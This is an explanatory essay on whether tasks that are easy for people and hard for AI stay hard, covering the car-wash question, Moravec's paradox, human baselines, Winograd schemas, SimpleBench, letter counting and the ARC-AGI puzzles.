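# Will tasks that people find easy and AI finds hard stay hard?

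## What it means for a task to be easy for people and hard for machines

Almost anyone can read distorted letters, solve small colored-grid puzzles, count the objects in a picture and fold clothes, but each of these tasks has been too hard for the best artificial intelligence (AI) systems of its day. Researchers use such tasks as benchmarks to measure progress in AI, and website operators use them as tests to let people in and keep automated programs out. Either kind of test works only as long as the task stays hard for machines.

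One example, which spread on social media in February 2026, asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) put the question to 53 language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On a single try, 42 answered "walk", on the grounds that 50 meters is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Over ten runs, five models were right every time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was wrong every time.

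Wunderlich also had 10,000 people choose between the same two options, and 71.5% chose to drive. That figure is a *human baseline*, the score that a stated group of people obtained on a test under stated conditions. The *gap* is the human baseline minus the best machine score on the same test at a given date. Most models failed this question, but five had perfect scores, so the gap was already −28.5 points. Whether 71.5% is a fair figure for people is discussed below.

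*Scaling* means adding training compute, data, model size or computation at the time of answering. A score can also change a lot without any change to the model, because it depends on the *harness*, the software around a model during a test, which controls what information the model receives and retains and what it can do. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 meters away, 20 times in each of six set-ups. The model was wrong every time when given only the question. An instruction to work through the situation, task, action and result raised its accuracy to 85%, and also adding a role description and details about the user's car raised it to 100%.

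### Three questions that get mixed up

The car-wash question is a *fixed test*, a set of items that does not change after release (here, a single item). A fixed test reaches *saturation* when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. The car-wash question was never hard for the five models with perfect scores, and it cannot be used to compare them.

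Whether the *task family* stays hard is a different question. A task family is a kind of task from which anyone can make any number of new items. Here the family is requests for advice in which some object has to be at the destination. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 142 everyday scenarios with different kinds of unstated requirements. The models averaged 84.2% overall but only 61.5% on the car-wash type. So models still had trouble with the family when a few of them had no difficulty with the original item.

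A high score on the family can also mislead, because a model that always picks the cautious option gets every such item right. Li and colleagues therefore built 100 pairs of scenarios, with only a minimal edit between the two scenarios in each pair. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the hidden requirement and reverses the action that people prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action almost every time the scenario called for it, but also chose it in 18% of trials where the scenario did not. Human raters made the same mistake about 10% of the time.

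Finally, can people always find some new task that is easy for them and hard for machines? Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) searched for such tasks in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. They had models write requests with an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or fueling a battery-electric car at a gas station, and rewrite them until a strong model got them wrong. The best of the 12 models they then tested, Claude Opus 4.7, got 54.8% of the 1,145 items right. Wu and colleagues accept that a test built from items that particular existing models got wrong (selection by failure) cannot show how often models fail in everyday use. It does show that a determined search could still find many failures in mid-2026.

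The three answers can differ. AI systems can master a fixed test while still failing at other tasks of the same kind, and they could master every known kind while people go on inventing new kinds that AI finds hard.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019, made the last of the three questions into a criterion for artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC is a set of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet wrote that AGI will be here when creating tasks "easy for regular humans but hard for AI becomes simply impossible". Greg Kamradt, president of the foundation that runs the ARC tests, called this an "observational definition" in Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel* and added that we do not have AGI as long as anyone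 can still find problems that humans can do and AI cannot.

ARC is therefore a *renewed test*, meaning that its makers write new items to challenge the newest machines. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the "residual gap" between AI and people as a moving target by definition, so new versions are needed as systems improve. Frontier systems scored below 1% on this third version in March 2026. By October, harnesses had achieved strong results on the third version's public environments, according to *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026).

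The criterion is awkward to apply as a definition of AGI. It covers every task anyone might think of, so no test score can establish that a system meets it, and people who find no counterexample may just not have searched long enough. A single odd task that stayed hard for a system would also be enough to disqualify it, even if it outdid people at everything else. The criterion also depends heavily on what "easy" means. Kamradt's wording requires only that humans can do the task, which includes many more tasks than Chollet's does.

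### Moravec's paradox

The best-known account of why such tasks exist is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that getting computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers is "comparatively easy", while giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old is "difficult or impossible".

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. The sensory and motor parts of the brain, he wrote in the book, encode "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world", while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Natural selection has therefore had ample time to make seeing and moving efficient, but hardly any to do the same for reasoning. Seeing and moving look easy because everyone does them without conscious effort, and reasoning looks hard because people are bad at it. If he is right, the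 effort a person needs for a task is a poor guide to how much computation it requires.

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) estimated that matching the edge and motion detection of a human retina would take about a billion computations per second, then the power of a leading supercomputer, and that matching a whole brain would take ten trillion. By Moravec's estimate, the average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world. Computers were also weak at common sense, so a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. The car-wash answer is the same kind of mistake. Moravec did not think these weaknesses were permanent. Computers had been getting a thousand times faster every twenty years, and Moravec expected the hardware to match even the well-developed parts of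 human intelligence in less than fifty years.

The popular version of the paradox leaves out the forecast and says only that what is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa. Arvind Narayanan's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) objects that nobody has tested this. A test would need a sample of tasks, each rated for how hard it is for people and how hard it is for AI. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and mostly ignore those that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks will show a strong negative correlation between the two ratings, whether or not one exists across all tasks. If 100 tasks fall evenly into the four combinations, how hard a task is for people doesn't predict how hard it is for AI. But if researchers leave out the 25 that are easy for both and the 25 that are hard for both, the other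 50 show a perfect negative correlation.

A forum post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, similarly argues that the paradox arises because people remember the surprising cases. It concludes that difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are unaligned, which is a weaker claim than that they are opposite. One commenter replied that the original, narrower observation about perception still held.

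The criticism is a good one against the slogan but weaker against Moravec himself, who compared particular skills and gave a reason for the difference. Researchers can also still study how long tasks that are easy for people stay hard for machines, without claiming anything about the other three combinations of easy and hard.

### Other explanations

Chollet's 2024 analysis puts the weight on training data. On this account a language model stores millions of small programs picked up from human writing and fetches whichever one the prompt calls for. It can reach any level of skill at a task given suitable data, and it fails when the task is new. (Chollet thought that o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, had started to get past this by recombining the programs.)

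The models seem to have the fact they need to answer the car-wash question, so missing data is not a convincing explanation for their failures. When Wu and colleagues removed the misleading framing and asked again, the models often produced the common sense they had failed to apply. That test covered answers in which the model had noticed the problem and complied anyway, so it tells us little about answers that never mentioned the problem. Li and colleagues have more direct evidence. They tested seven models whose internal probabilities they could read, varying the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. In every model, the preference for walking fell as the distance grew, following much the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, where no car is needed. The need for the car only shifted the curve by a roughly constant amount. The six models that failed at short range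 switched to driving somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. They weighed the need for the car against the distance, when that need alone should have decided the answer.

A task may also be easy for people because it reaches them in a form that suits them. Language models read text in chunks of several characters, called tokens, and do not see the individual letters. A person sees an ARC puzzle as colored squares, while the ARC Prize Foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 the grids as arrays of integers. Steve Newman's *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (2025) argued that AI systems would do better at ARC if their developers designed them for that kind of visual input and output. With pictures, the difference may go beyond format. People constantly move their eyes, using what they have just guessed to decide where to look next, and *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) attributes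 many failures of image-reading models to the lack of such a loop. Much of the gap between models and people remained even when the models could write code to inspect the images.

What is hard for machines also depends on what developers choose to train. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, today's reasoning models can automate a domain if the underlying model knows enough about it and something can check answers exactly. Meeting both conditions costs money, so developers first automate the domains where the investment pays off. Narayanan suggests something similar about law, where a program can't get immediate and accurate feedback on millions of arguments the way a chess program can on millions of games.

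These accounts lead to different forecasts. If evolution sets the order, machines should master perception and movement last. If data and investment set it, a gap should close soon after somebody decides to close it, and publishing a benchmark with checkable answers is a good way to prompt that decision. If the gaps come from the form of the input, one design change could close gaps in several families of tasks at once. The history of computer vision is evidence against the evolutionary ordering. As Narayanan points out, object recognition improved dramatically around 2012 and 2013, when graphics chips made it practical to use ideas that mostly predated *Mind Children*. This history fits rather well with Moravec's other belief, that perception was held back by a lack of computing power.

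### Human baselines

All of this assumes that people do find the tasks easy, and the evidence for that is often thinner than it looks.

Human scores depend on who the people are, how many there are, and what they were doing. Wunderlich's 10,000 people had two buttons and, in the write-up's words, "no time to think". The trained volunteers who rated scenarios for Li and colleagues chose the right action in 96.5% of cases where the hidden requirement applied. Their questions were different, and Li and colleagues also kept only scenarios on which at least four of five raters agreed, which they acknowledge makes the human figure optimistic. Even so, one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored slightly higher than the raters on the paired score, 0.876 to 0.867. The human baseline in *An Exam for Active Observers* is 96.1%, averaged over three participants. Three people can show that the items are doable,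 but they are a weak guide to what the public would score.

The largest distortion comes from confusing an average with a pooled result. Kamradt told Scientific American that 400 people took ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzles, and that the average person scored 66%. A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, gives the average as 60%. Yet the pooled answers of five to ten people contain a correct solution to every task. There is no contradiction here. If each person solves a given task with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n people solves it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.66 and n = 5 that is 99.5%. With p = 0.3 and n = 10 it is still 97%, for a task that most people fail. (Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the hardest ones need more people than this suggests.)

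Pooled results are nonetheless reported as if they described a typical person. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, says humans reach "near-100% accuracy on all ARC-AGI versions with minimal effort". The choice between the pooled result and the average person's score can determine whether a machine appears better or worse than humans. A machine scoring 80% on ARC-AGI-2 would be 14 points above Kamradt's average person and 20 points below the pool.

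The percentage of people who answer a question correctly also measures something different from the percentage of runs in which a model does. Wunderlich remarks that GPT-5, which was right in seven runs out of ten, was about as reliable as the average human. But GPT-5 gave different answers to the same question, while the human score of 71.5% came from 10,000 people who each answered once. That score is compatible with every person giving the same answer each time they are asked.

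Better reporting could fix some of this. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, developers should state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. If the human figure is neither a mean nor the same measure used for the model, developers should explain the choice. For expert work, even that may not be enough. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, reports no human baseline because the pass rate would depend on the financial modelers' experience, how much time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work before grading, and none of these has a standard setting. Instead, it estimates how long a person would need for each task.

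## Language puzzles: Winograd schemas and SimpleBench

Li and colleagues' pairs of scenarios, in which one changed word reverses the right answer, resemble the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older test of language understanding. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010 as a better test than the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. It is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "advocated" replaces "feared", even though the grammar is the same.

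The best-known pair is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too [small/large]." An object doesn't fit in a container if the object is too large or the container is too small. So "it" must be the trophy if the word is "large" and the suitcase if the word is "small". People work this out so quickly that they may not notice the pronoun is ambiguous. In 2011 it seemed reasonable to suppose that a program would need the same knowledge about objects and containers to do the same, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a history co-written by two of the test's creators.

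The pairs are meant to prevent shortcuts. The two sentences differ by only a word or two but have different answers, so any clue that doesn't depend on the changed wording points to the same noun both times and is right exactly once. A program that always chooses the nearest noun, for example, picks the suitcase in both versions. The test would use one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so this program would be right half the time, the same as guessing.

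The changed word itself could still give a clue. The rules excluded "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]", because pills can't be pregnant. They also excluded a pair about a racecar and a school bus with the changed word "fast" or "slow", because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together in text. By contrast, "large" and "small" go with trophies about as well as with suitcases. The creators therefore thought that counting which words appear together could not solve a proper schema, because the counts would give no reason to prefer either noun.

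Such pairs turned out to be hard to write. Davis wrote most of the original collection in the summer of 2010, at about three pairs an hour, and many promising ideas failed. One said that Tom's books were full of mistakes and that some of "them" were "foolish" or "worthless". It didn't work because "foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than "foolish book". The version of the test that most researchers used has only 273 sentences, and a later study found that simple word associations could solve 37 of them. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, which people say of roofs and not of trees. These flaws can't explain a high score, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed at the rest would average about 57%.

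### From guessing to 90%

The only Winograd schema competition took place in 2016. Six systems entered, and the best got 58% on 60 problems. The problems used ambiguous pronouns from existing writing, and the organizers chose them for a qualifying round because they were easier to collect than full Winograd schemas. Most entrants had given their programs the specific knowledge needed for published examples, and those programs did no better than chance on new ones.

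Language models then improved scores substantially within three years. These models learn to predict words from very large amounts of text, so one way to use them is to replace the pronoun with each noun in turn and choose the version the model gives the higher probability. The scores below, collected by Kocijan and colleagues, are for the 273-sentence version. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task.

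| Year | Model | Fine-tuning on pronoun problems | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Small custom-built language models | None | 63.7% |
| 2019 | BERT (Google) | None | 60.3% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | None | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT | Two sets of pronoun examples | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa (Facebook) | WinoGrande, a large set of similar sentences | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | None | 88.3% |

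Training aimed at Winograd schemas clearly helped. BERT scored about 12 points higher with it than without it, although the two results come from different studies. Such training also produced the first score above 90%. But GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, scored almost 18 points higher than GPT-2 without such training. So scale alone would have brought models to nearly the same score a few months later. Step-by-step reasoning didn't contribute, because these systems only compared the possible answers.

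GPT-3's training text came largely from the web, where the test sentences had been available for years, so it may have included them. In a 2021 study that the history discusses, Elazar and colleagues cited this kind of leakage, lax scoring and leftover flaws in the sentences as reasons to doubt the apparent progress.

Scores also depended on the form of the question. GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests, included Winograd schemas but gave the sentence about the councilmen and asked whether "The demonstrators feared violence" followed from it. In 2018, systems built on BERT did no better at this than a program that always gives the most common answer. Kocijan and colleagues found that a model did much better when they turned the examples back into questions about a pronoun. By June 2019, the best score was 89%.

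RoBERTa's 90.1% was either two points below human performance or almost four points above it, depending on which measurement of human performance is used. The schemas' creators had expected people to score close to 100%. In a 2015 study, people scored 92.1% on 143 of the schemas, while another paper gives a figure of 86.5% for all 273 in a footnote, without explaining how it was obtained. By either measurement, the gap had shrunk from tens of points to a few.

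### Did the test measure common sense?

Some people had expected AI to pass the test without much progress on the underlying problem. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this narrow type of puzzle without improving machine understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, said it was the sort of problem a smart graduate student could solve with the right resources. Vid Kocijan, the history's first author, was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

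Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the challenge was easy for people and easy to score, as intended, but did not adequately test common sense. Their main argument is that people can use the knowledge behind the trophy sentence, of when things fit into containers, to follow a story about packing, plan how to load a truck, or write a program for a robot that loads one. A model that picks the right noun may not be able to do any of this. The challenge's creators had assumed that because people use common sense to resolve pronouns, machines would have to use it as well.

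When Elazar and colleagues corrected for the problems they had identified, existing models' scores fell significantly. Other researchers built sets of correct and incorrect explanations for Winograd schemas and found that models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation.

This is good evidence against the fine-tuned systems of 2019. It is weaker against models like GPT-3 because, as noted in the history, Elazar and colleagues concentrated on systems with task-specific training. The more recent car-wash experiments are more informative about current models. The models that Li and colleagues tested handled most everyday scenarios with unstated requirements, which is hard without much common-sense knowledge. They scored much lower on the car-wash type, which suggests that they apply this knowledge unevenly, so Kocijan and colleagues were right that success with pronouns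 would not guarantee success elsewhere.

The history now favors longer tasks, such as reading a whole document and answering questions freely, or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions, but a program can't score those as easily as a choice between two nouns. The original challenge left out explanations because nobody had a clear way to grade them, and the history suggests that leaving them out may have hastened the challenge's defeat.

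### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues tried another remedy, a much larger and harder version called WinoGrande. They paid crowd workers to write about 44,000 sentences, then used an algorithm to remove the ones that were easy for the wrong reasons. The algorithm used RoBERTa to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, trained many simple classifiers on random samples of these lists, and repeatedly discarded sentences that more than 75% of the classifiers got right. About 12,000 remained. This is a form of selection by failure, although the failures were by simple classifiers, not complete systems.

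As a side effect, the filter often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. By Kocijan and colleagues' count, 56% of the remaining questions had no twin, so they lacked the protection that made a Winograd schema hard to solve by shortcut. Other questions were bad in themselves. In one, square tablecloths won't cover round tables, and the solver has to say which of the two was square.

People scored 94% on WinoGrande, and RoBERTa began at 79.1%. By 2021, about two years after the test was released, a fine-tuned version of T5, a larger Google model, had come close to the human score with 91.3%. WinoGrande was meant to be harder than the original Winograd challenge, but training on its sentences had also raised RoBERTa's score on the original to 90.1%.

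### SimpleBench

By 2024 language models had matched or passed ordinary people on most text tests. SimpleBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that require no specialist knowledge, was designed to find where people still did better. It covers reasoning about space and time, social intelligence, and what its makers call "linguistic adversarial robustness", meaning trick questions.

In one of SimpleBench's public questions, Beth puts four whole ice cubes into a frying pan at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, some more at the start of the third and none in the fourth. She adds an average of five cubes per minute while the pan is frying a crispy egg. How many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute? An average of five over four minutes makes 20 cubes, and subtracting the first nine leaves 11 for the third minute. Both 20 and 11 are among the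 options. The answer is zero, because ice melts in a pan hot enough to fry an egg.

SimpleBench has 213 questions with six options each, according to a description by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. A model's score is its average over five runs. Guessing would get 16.7%, but OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored only 10.7%, so the wrong answers are attractive enough to make a weak model do worse than chance. The standard prompt tells the model that it always picks "the most realistic answer", which is a useful hint for questions like the one about ice in a hot pan.

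The human baseline of 83.7% comes from nine people. According to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the maker of an AI web browser, they were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and each answered 25 questions. That makes 225 answers, or about one per question in the benchmark. The human and machine figures are at least comparable in that both are averages of single attempts.

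The best machine score rose by about 45 points in two years:

| When | Leading model | Score | Gap to the human baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 41.7% | 42.0 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 51.6% | 32.1 |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, newer version | 62.4% | 21.3 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% | 7.3 |
| Before June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 79.6% | 4.1 |
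| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 81.9% | 1.8 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | −2.9 |

Doroshenko recorded Fable 5's lead in a June 2026 newsletter of benchmark results. The SimpleBench site listed Fable 5 as the top model and said that people still outperformed every model tested. The site has since crossed out the claim about people, along with the words "Still Surpasses" in its subtitle. When Tabbit copied the leaderboard on September 8, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had 86.6%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro had 86.5%, and the standard GPT-6 Astra had 83.6%, just below the human baseline. Fable 5.1 was probably the first model to beat that baseline, because Vals AI's evaluation of it, *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), came out on September 1, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later, as Willison noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026).

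The exact week in which AI passed the human baseline is uncertain. With 225 answers, chance alone gives the baseline a margin of error of roughly five points either way, and differences among the nine people would widen it. The true average for people like them could easily be 80%, which Fable 5 had already passed in June, or 88%, which Fable 5.1 had not passed in September. SimpleBench no longer shows a human advantage, but it is not saturated at 86.6%.

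### What raised the SimpleBench scores

The SimpleBench leaderboard of November 2025 lists 51 models, including several from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's V3 scored 18.9%. R1, which DeepSeek made by training the same base model to reason at length before answering, scored 30.9%. A May 2025 version of R1, no larger but with more of this training, scored 40.8%, more than double V3's score.

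Size mattered as well as reasoning, and the best results came from models that were both large and trained to reason. The smaller o1-mini reasons in much the same way as o1-preview but scored 18.1%, barely above guessing. Among models that don't reason at length, GPT-4.5, which OpenAI built mainly by scaling up, scored 34.5%, almost twice GPT-4o's 17.8%. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5.1 scored 53.2%, three and a half points less than GPT-5. On some other tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones.

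Extended reasoning added little to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, which was 46.4% with it on and 44.9% with it off. The standard prompt already includes an instruction to think step by step, so the lower score involved some reasoning too. The small difference is therefore not evidence that reasoning is unimportant.

Training aimed at trick questions may also have contributed. Some of the questions are public, and a developer could easily write thousands in the same style. The companies don't publish enough detail about their training data for anyone to tell how much of the improvement on the leaderboard came from this.

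Other trick questions remained hard, which is one reason to suspect that the improvement is partly specific to SimpleBench. In mid-2026, when the best models scored around 80% on SimpleBench, the best model that Wu and colleagues tested still failed almost half of their requests with impossible premises. Those requests were selected because models had failed them, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Even so, models clearly still struggled with some kinds of trick questions when they reached the human baseline on SimpleBench's 213 questions.

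### Counting the r's in "strawberry"

A much simpler question became the standard joke about language models in 2024: how many times does the letter r appear in "strawberry"? *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that most models answered two, when the correct answer is three.

The error begins with how models receive text. A model works with numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) explains that developers don't use one token per letter because a model would have to make far too many predictions to write a sentence, or one per word because it would need far too many different tokens.

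The usual compromise is *byte-pair encoding*, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes as learning chunks of words from how often they occur. The algorithm starts with single characters, finds the most common adjacent pair in a large body of text, and merges it into a new token. It repeats this with the enlarged set of tokens until it has as many as the developer wants. Common sequences of letters become single tokens, whether or not they are meaningful parts of a word. Depending on the model, "strawberry" is one token or a few.

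*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) gives the example of "unbelievable", which GPT-4o receives as three numbers. They stand for "un", "bel" and "ievable" but don't show the letters in each piece. To count the e's, the model needs to have learned that the second piece contains one and the third contains two, and then add them up.

The *Primer* says that models therefore "cannot reason over the word", which is too strong. The same ChatGPT models that gave the wrong answer could list the letters of "strawberry" in order when asked, and could then count the r's in their own list. So they had learned the spelling from their training text, but failed when they had to recall it and count in one step. Writing the word out gave each letter its own token, which let the models count the r's.

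*Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) tested this explanation more directly. It used strings made up of two different letters, such as a's and b's, and put separators between the letters so that GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would receive each letter separately. Accuracy varied substantially with how the string was split, even though the number of letters to count was the same.

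Reasoning models began using the workaround without being told to. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, code-named Strawberry, took about 22 seconds to spell out the word and check its count. Scale had not solved the problem by then. GPT-4o, among the largest models in wide use, still failed often when *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* tested it on counting the r's in 7,790 different words. That paper also considers fine-tuning on letter counting as a remedy. Developers may well have trained on the famous example, so a correct answer for "strawberry" alone is weak evidence that a model can count letters in general.

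In March 2026, *From Tokens To Agents* described the strawberry error as one that models made "until recently". Models still struggle with related tasks when the letters are in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models answer elementary questions correctly and consistently. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. Models from several companies got it wrong in November 2026. Text tokens can't be the cause, because the model has to find the letters in the image. Extra reasoning, which fixed the original problem, also helped much less with the test's visual questions than with its written ones.

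## Abstract puzzles: the three ARC-AGI tests

The three ARC-AGI tests use no language, whereas the strawberry question and the Winograd schemas depend on text, which is what language models train on. Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 with a paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which argued that intelligence lies in how efficiently a system picks up new skills, not in how well it performs skills it has practiced.

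In the first two versions, each puzzle consists of a few pairs of grids, up to 30 cells on a side and in ten colors. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. As *ARC-AGI-3* explains, every puzzle has its own rule, so memorized answers don't help, and a few examples are not enough for statistical learning methods that need millions. The solver needs only "core knowledge", such as basic geometry and the idea that objects hold together.

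The following puzzle is simpler than most real ones. G is gray, R is red, B is blue, and a dot is an empty cell.

```
Example 1               Example 2               Test
input      output       input      output       input      output
. . . .    . . . .      G . . .    G . . .      G G G G    ? ? ? ?
. R . .    . . . .      G . . B    G B . .      . . . .    ? ? ? ?
. . . .    . R . .      G . . .    G . . .      . R . .    ? ? ? ?
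G G G G    G G G G      G . R .    G R . .      . B . .    ? ? ? ?
```

Several rules fit the first example. The red square might move down one cell, or it might fall until it lands on something. The second example rules out both, because the squares in it move left, the red one by one cell and the blue one by two. Both examples fit a rule in which each colored square slides toward the gray bar until something stops it.

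In the test grid the bar is at the top, so red moves up one cell and stops against it. Blue is directly below red, and neither example has two squares in the same line. People's core knowledge includes the assumption that one solid thing can't pass through another, so they move blue up one cell too and leave it just under red. A single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

Language models get the grids as numbers, with 5 for gray and 0 for an empty cell, so the first row of the second example is 5, 0, 0, 0. The model has to work out that the 5s at the start of four separate rows form a vertical bar.

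### ARC-AGI-1: five years, then one model

People find the original puzzles fairly easy, but not trivial. *H-ARC* (LeGris et al., 2024) tested 1,729 people on the 800 public puzzles. They averaged 76% on the 400 training puzzles and 64% on the 400 evaluation puzzles, which are harder. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute force. Its program tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced the examples, and most entrants took the same approach for the next three years.

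Language models did worse than that. ARC Prize reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, even though developers had scaled up their models enormously in that time. Contest entries improved faster. The best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024, according to ARC Prize (2024). The main new technique was test-time training, in which a system briefly trains on the examples in each new puzzle before answering it.

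Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the foundation's spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Going by LeGris and colleagues' averages, even the lower score was about as good as an ordinary person's, or better, though o3 faced a different set of puzzles. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had saturated the test with a score of 97.5% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

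Models that answer without reasoning at length still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so more data and larger models were not enough by themselves. Scaling up computation at the time of answering helped a lot. But o3 had also trained on the public training puzzles, so its score reflects some practice as well as reasoning.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but its puzzles require longer chains of reasoning. In some, the solver has to apply several rules in sequence, and in others, the solver has to interpret a shape as a symbol. People need about five minutes for each puzzle, ten times as long as for ARC-AGI-1.

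In its report on o3, ARC Prize had predicted that the new test might cut the model's score to under 30%, while a smart person would still score over 95%. In spring 2025, o3 scored 3%. The average person scored 60% or 66%, depending on the source, which was also lower than the forecast for a smart person.

Both averages seem to come from the same round of testing, so they probably differ in what they include, though neither source gives the details. The foundation wanted the final test to contain only puzzles that people had solved, so an average that included the rejected puzzles would be lower. Counting puzzles that people abandoned as failures would also lower the average. Either choice could easily account for the six-point difference.

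The scores below are for the foundation's semi-private puzzles, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' servers to test their models. The figures for late 2025 come from ARC Prize (2025), and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the foundation's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The scores cover only some models, and others may have led in between.

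| When | System | Score | Average person (66%) minus score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 2025 | o3 | 3% | 63 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | 28.4 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 12 |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.1% | −6.1 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | −24.4 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | −29.8 |

Poetiq is a startup that doesn't train its own large models. Its software has an existing model propose a solution, check it and revise it. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (December 25, 2025) reported that Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2, for under $8 a puzzle. So AI passed the average person around the end of 2025, nine months after the test launched, or a few months later if only hidden puzzles count.

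The foundation believes that models reached this level partly by practicing on similar puzzles. Because a program can check answers to ARC puzzles, a developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles, train it on the reasoning behind the solutions that pass, and repeat. After millions of puzzles, the hidden test would contain few kinds of rule the model hadn't seen.

*ARC-AGI-3* gives one piece of evidence for this. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. In its reasoning, the model nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colors that ARC assigns to those numbers. So Gemini had seen a good deal of ARC material. We can't tell from this how much the material raised its score. The original public puzzles had been online since 2019, so it would have been surprising if Gemini had seen none.

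Some of the puzzles can be solved without a large model. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a 2026 program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and a small fraction of a cent per puzzle.

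### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Static puzzles all have the same form, so a developer can generate millions of them. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced them with small video games, each with its own mechanics.

The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colors and can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also required that random play should beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though they made an exception for some of the easy first levels.

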